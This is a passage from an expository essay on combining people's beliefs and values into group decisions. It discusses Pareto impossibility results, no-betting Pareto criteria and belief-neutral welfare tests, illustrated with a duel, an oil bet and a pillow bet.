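The men's own preferences depend only on the top two rows. The group would have to give the bottom two rows no weight to be sure of respecting every agreement between them. But the weight on each row is the weight on one man's credences multiplied by the weight on one man's utilities. We can give both bottom rows no weight only by taking the credences and the utilities from the same man, which makes him a dictator.

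Very unequal weights can avoid the problem in a particular case. If the first man had 97 per cent of the weight in both averages, the group would accept this duel. But it would refuse a duel in which losing was worth −8, even though both men would still accept it (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1).

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proves a similar result for people who meet Savage's conditions for rational choice. If the group must meet them too, only a dictatorship satisfies the ordinary Pareto principle, and no method satisfies the stronger version. Even a dictatorship violates it, because the dictator may be indifferent between two options when someone else prefers one. Both results need technical assumptions about how much people differ. If the duellists had the same credences, for example, the bottom two rows would repeat the top two and the conflict would disappear.

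So we have to give up either the Pareto principle or the idea that a group should choose as a rational individual does. According to Mongin, most writers on the theorem would give up the principle. The duel supports them, because each man believes he will probably kill the other, and neither man's own preference takes that death, shown in the bottom two rows, into account.

### Following agreement only where beliefs agree

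Gilboa and colleagues propose in their 2004 paper to keep the Pareto principle for options whose chances everyone agrees on. If the two gentlemen were equally happy to settle their quarrel with either of two coin tosses, and both thought the coins fair, the group should be indifferent too. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group follows this rule exactly when its credences are a weighted sum of its members' credences and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. Averaging beliefs and values separately is then possible after all. (We need further conditions to make sure that none of the weights is negative.)

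The duellists disagree about the chances, so the restricted rule doesn't require the group to follow them. It doesn't forbid the duel either, although a group that weighted the two men equally would reject it. Gilboa and colleagues say they aren't arguing against the duel, only against using the men's agreement to justify it. They also worry that if the impossibility results were taken to mean that there is no way to combine everyone's preferences, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the whole of society.

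However, even people who agree about the chances can mislead us. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We then ask them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls (none or two) between them. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90 per cent.

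If both say 10 per cent, they must both have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their credences would give 10 per cent, and the restricted rule would have the group bet against this certainty. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection, and adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would already know enough to pool their private information.

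Averaging people's credences also causes trouble when the group learns something, because averaging first and then updating on the new evidence can give a different answer from letting each person update first. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid this by averaging utilities in the usual way but combining credences geometrically, which means raising each person's credence to a power that represents their weight, multiplying the results together, and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

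More recent work considers people who have a range of credences. Suppose two doctors both think that a treatment's chance of success is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. An earlier rule requires every credence in the group's range to be a weighted average of credences that its members consider possible, so the group could settle on exactly 50 per cent. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes the converse requirement that, however we pick one credence from each member's range, the group's range must include some weighted average of them. If we pick 20 per cent from both doctors, the only average is 20 per cent, so the group's range must include it. The same is true of every other credence in the doctors' range, so the group can't be more certain than they are.

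### Looking for one belief that would justify the deal

The restricted rule says nothing about most business deals, because the parties rarely agree on the odds. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, want to approve some of these deals without approving bets. They compare three trades:

- Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap.
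- Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to end up with about $1.33.
- Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million investment if it fails. She is 90 per cent sure of success but won't risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30 per cent, but agrees to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit.

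The fruit swap and the oil bet are mathematically the same, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, whereas nobody is wrong about which fruit he likes. Agnes and Barry also disagree, but their deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. If both of them thought the chance was 30 per cent, Barry would still expect to gain $0.8 million (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1), and Agnes would still get half the profit without risking anything.

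Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a deal as an improvement only if it passes two tests. Everyone involved must prefer it given their actual beliefs, and there must be some belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. The duel fails the second test because the first man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance is below 1/6. But calling off the duel doesn't count as an improvement either, because both men would rather fight.

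We can apply the second test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and a bank to name one set of probabilities under which both would gain from a trade. But the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose the duel has a third possible outcome, in which both men miss and become lifelong friends. Each gives this outcome a utility of 2, but neither thinks it could happen. If both were 90 per cent sure of it, and thought the other two outcomes equally likely, they would expect a utility of 1.6 from the duel, so the duel would now count as an improvement.

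Gilboa and colleagues accept that their test is sensitive to far-fetched possibilities like this, and say we need to take care over which ones we include. They still allow beliefs that nobody holds, because once we know that some people are wrong, all of them might be. The economist Xiangyu Qu would instead require the shared belief to be consistent with what the parties agree on. This would rule out a shared belief that the duellists might end up as friends, because they agree that they won't.

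### The pillow bet

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, tell a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued over what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90 per cent sure the filling was natural, while Bob put the chance at 10 per cent. They bet $100 on it. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35 (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100), although together they were certain to lose $50.

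Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest judging such a bet under every reasonable belief, by which they normally mean each person's own belief and every weighted average of them. If the bet lowers total welfare under all of these, it is worse than not betting. We don't need to know what is in the pillow, because the $100 only passes from one bettor to the other and the $50 is lost either way. Similarly, the duel leaves the two men 4 points worse off in total whoever wins (1 − 5), so it is worse than not fighting.

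Adding up the men's utilities assumes that we can compare them, and someone who shared the first man's confidence and cared much more about his welfare than the second man's might favour the duel. Another version of Brunnermeier and colleagues' test avoids this problem by checking whether, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would leave everyone better off. If Joe is right about the odds, the bet will transfer $80 from Bob to Joe on average, and both would do better if Bob handed over $80 and they left the pillow alone. If the first duellist is right about his chances, the second will probably die, and both would gain if the second could pay the first enough to call off the duel.

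The three proposals give different verdicts:

| Proposal | The duel | The pillow bet | Agnes and Barry's deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow agreement only where beliefs agree | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Look for one belief that would justify the deal | Not an improvement | Not an improvement | An improvement |
| Judge by every reasonable belief | Worse than not fighting | Worse than not betting | Better than no deal |

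The last proposal is the strictest, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose Bob had been 90 per cent sure that the pillow was full of poison, and that getting rid of a poisonous pillow was worth $100. Cutting it open would then lose $35 on average if Joe was right about the odds and gain $85 if Bob was. Brunnermeier and colleagues would not intervene in such cases.

### Letting people bet on their own beliefs

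Even if a bet makes people worse off as a group, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone should stop them. Joe and Bob may have enjoyed the argument enough to make it worth losing a pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept this, and would ask the two men for their reasons before criticising the bet. The test Brunnermeier and colleagues propose also requires good evidence that someone's beliefs are distorted.

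A libertarian could add that Joe and Bob are adults who risked only their own money. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that each man believed he was taking money from someone who was making a mistake. They describe this as harming the other person, although one of the three disagrees with stretching the term "externality" to cover it. But Bob would have denied that he was being harmed, and the libertarian can ask why Joe's opinion of Bob's prospects should count for more than Bob's own.

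Some defenders of betting deny that differences in belief are any more suspect than differences in taste. They treat probabilities as just part of our description of how someone chooses, so they see the oil bet as no more objectionable than the fruit swap. (Someone who thinks credences measure how much we care about different possible worlds could say the same.) Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but point out that we ask experts how likely things are, not what our tastes should be. Once we know the price of oil, we will know whether Ann or Bill lost the bet, but no later discovery will show that Alice was wrong to prefer apples.

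Bets can also help people who take no part in them. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that traders may do too little research if prices soon reveal their findings to everyone else. Traders who expect to profit from their disagreements have an extra reason to do research, and other people can use the resulting prices to protect themselves against risks. Banning bets between people who disagree would prevent some of that research as well as the losses. This is a better defence of the oil bet than of the duel, because other people learn little from a duel.
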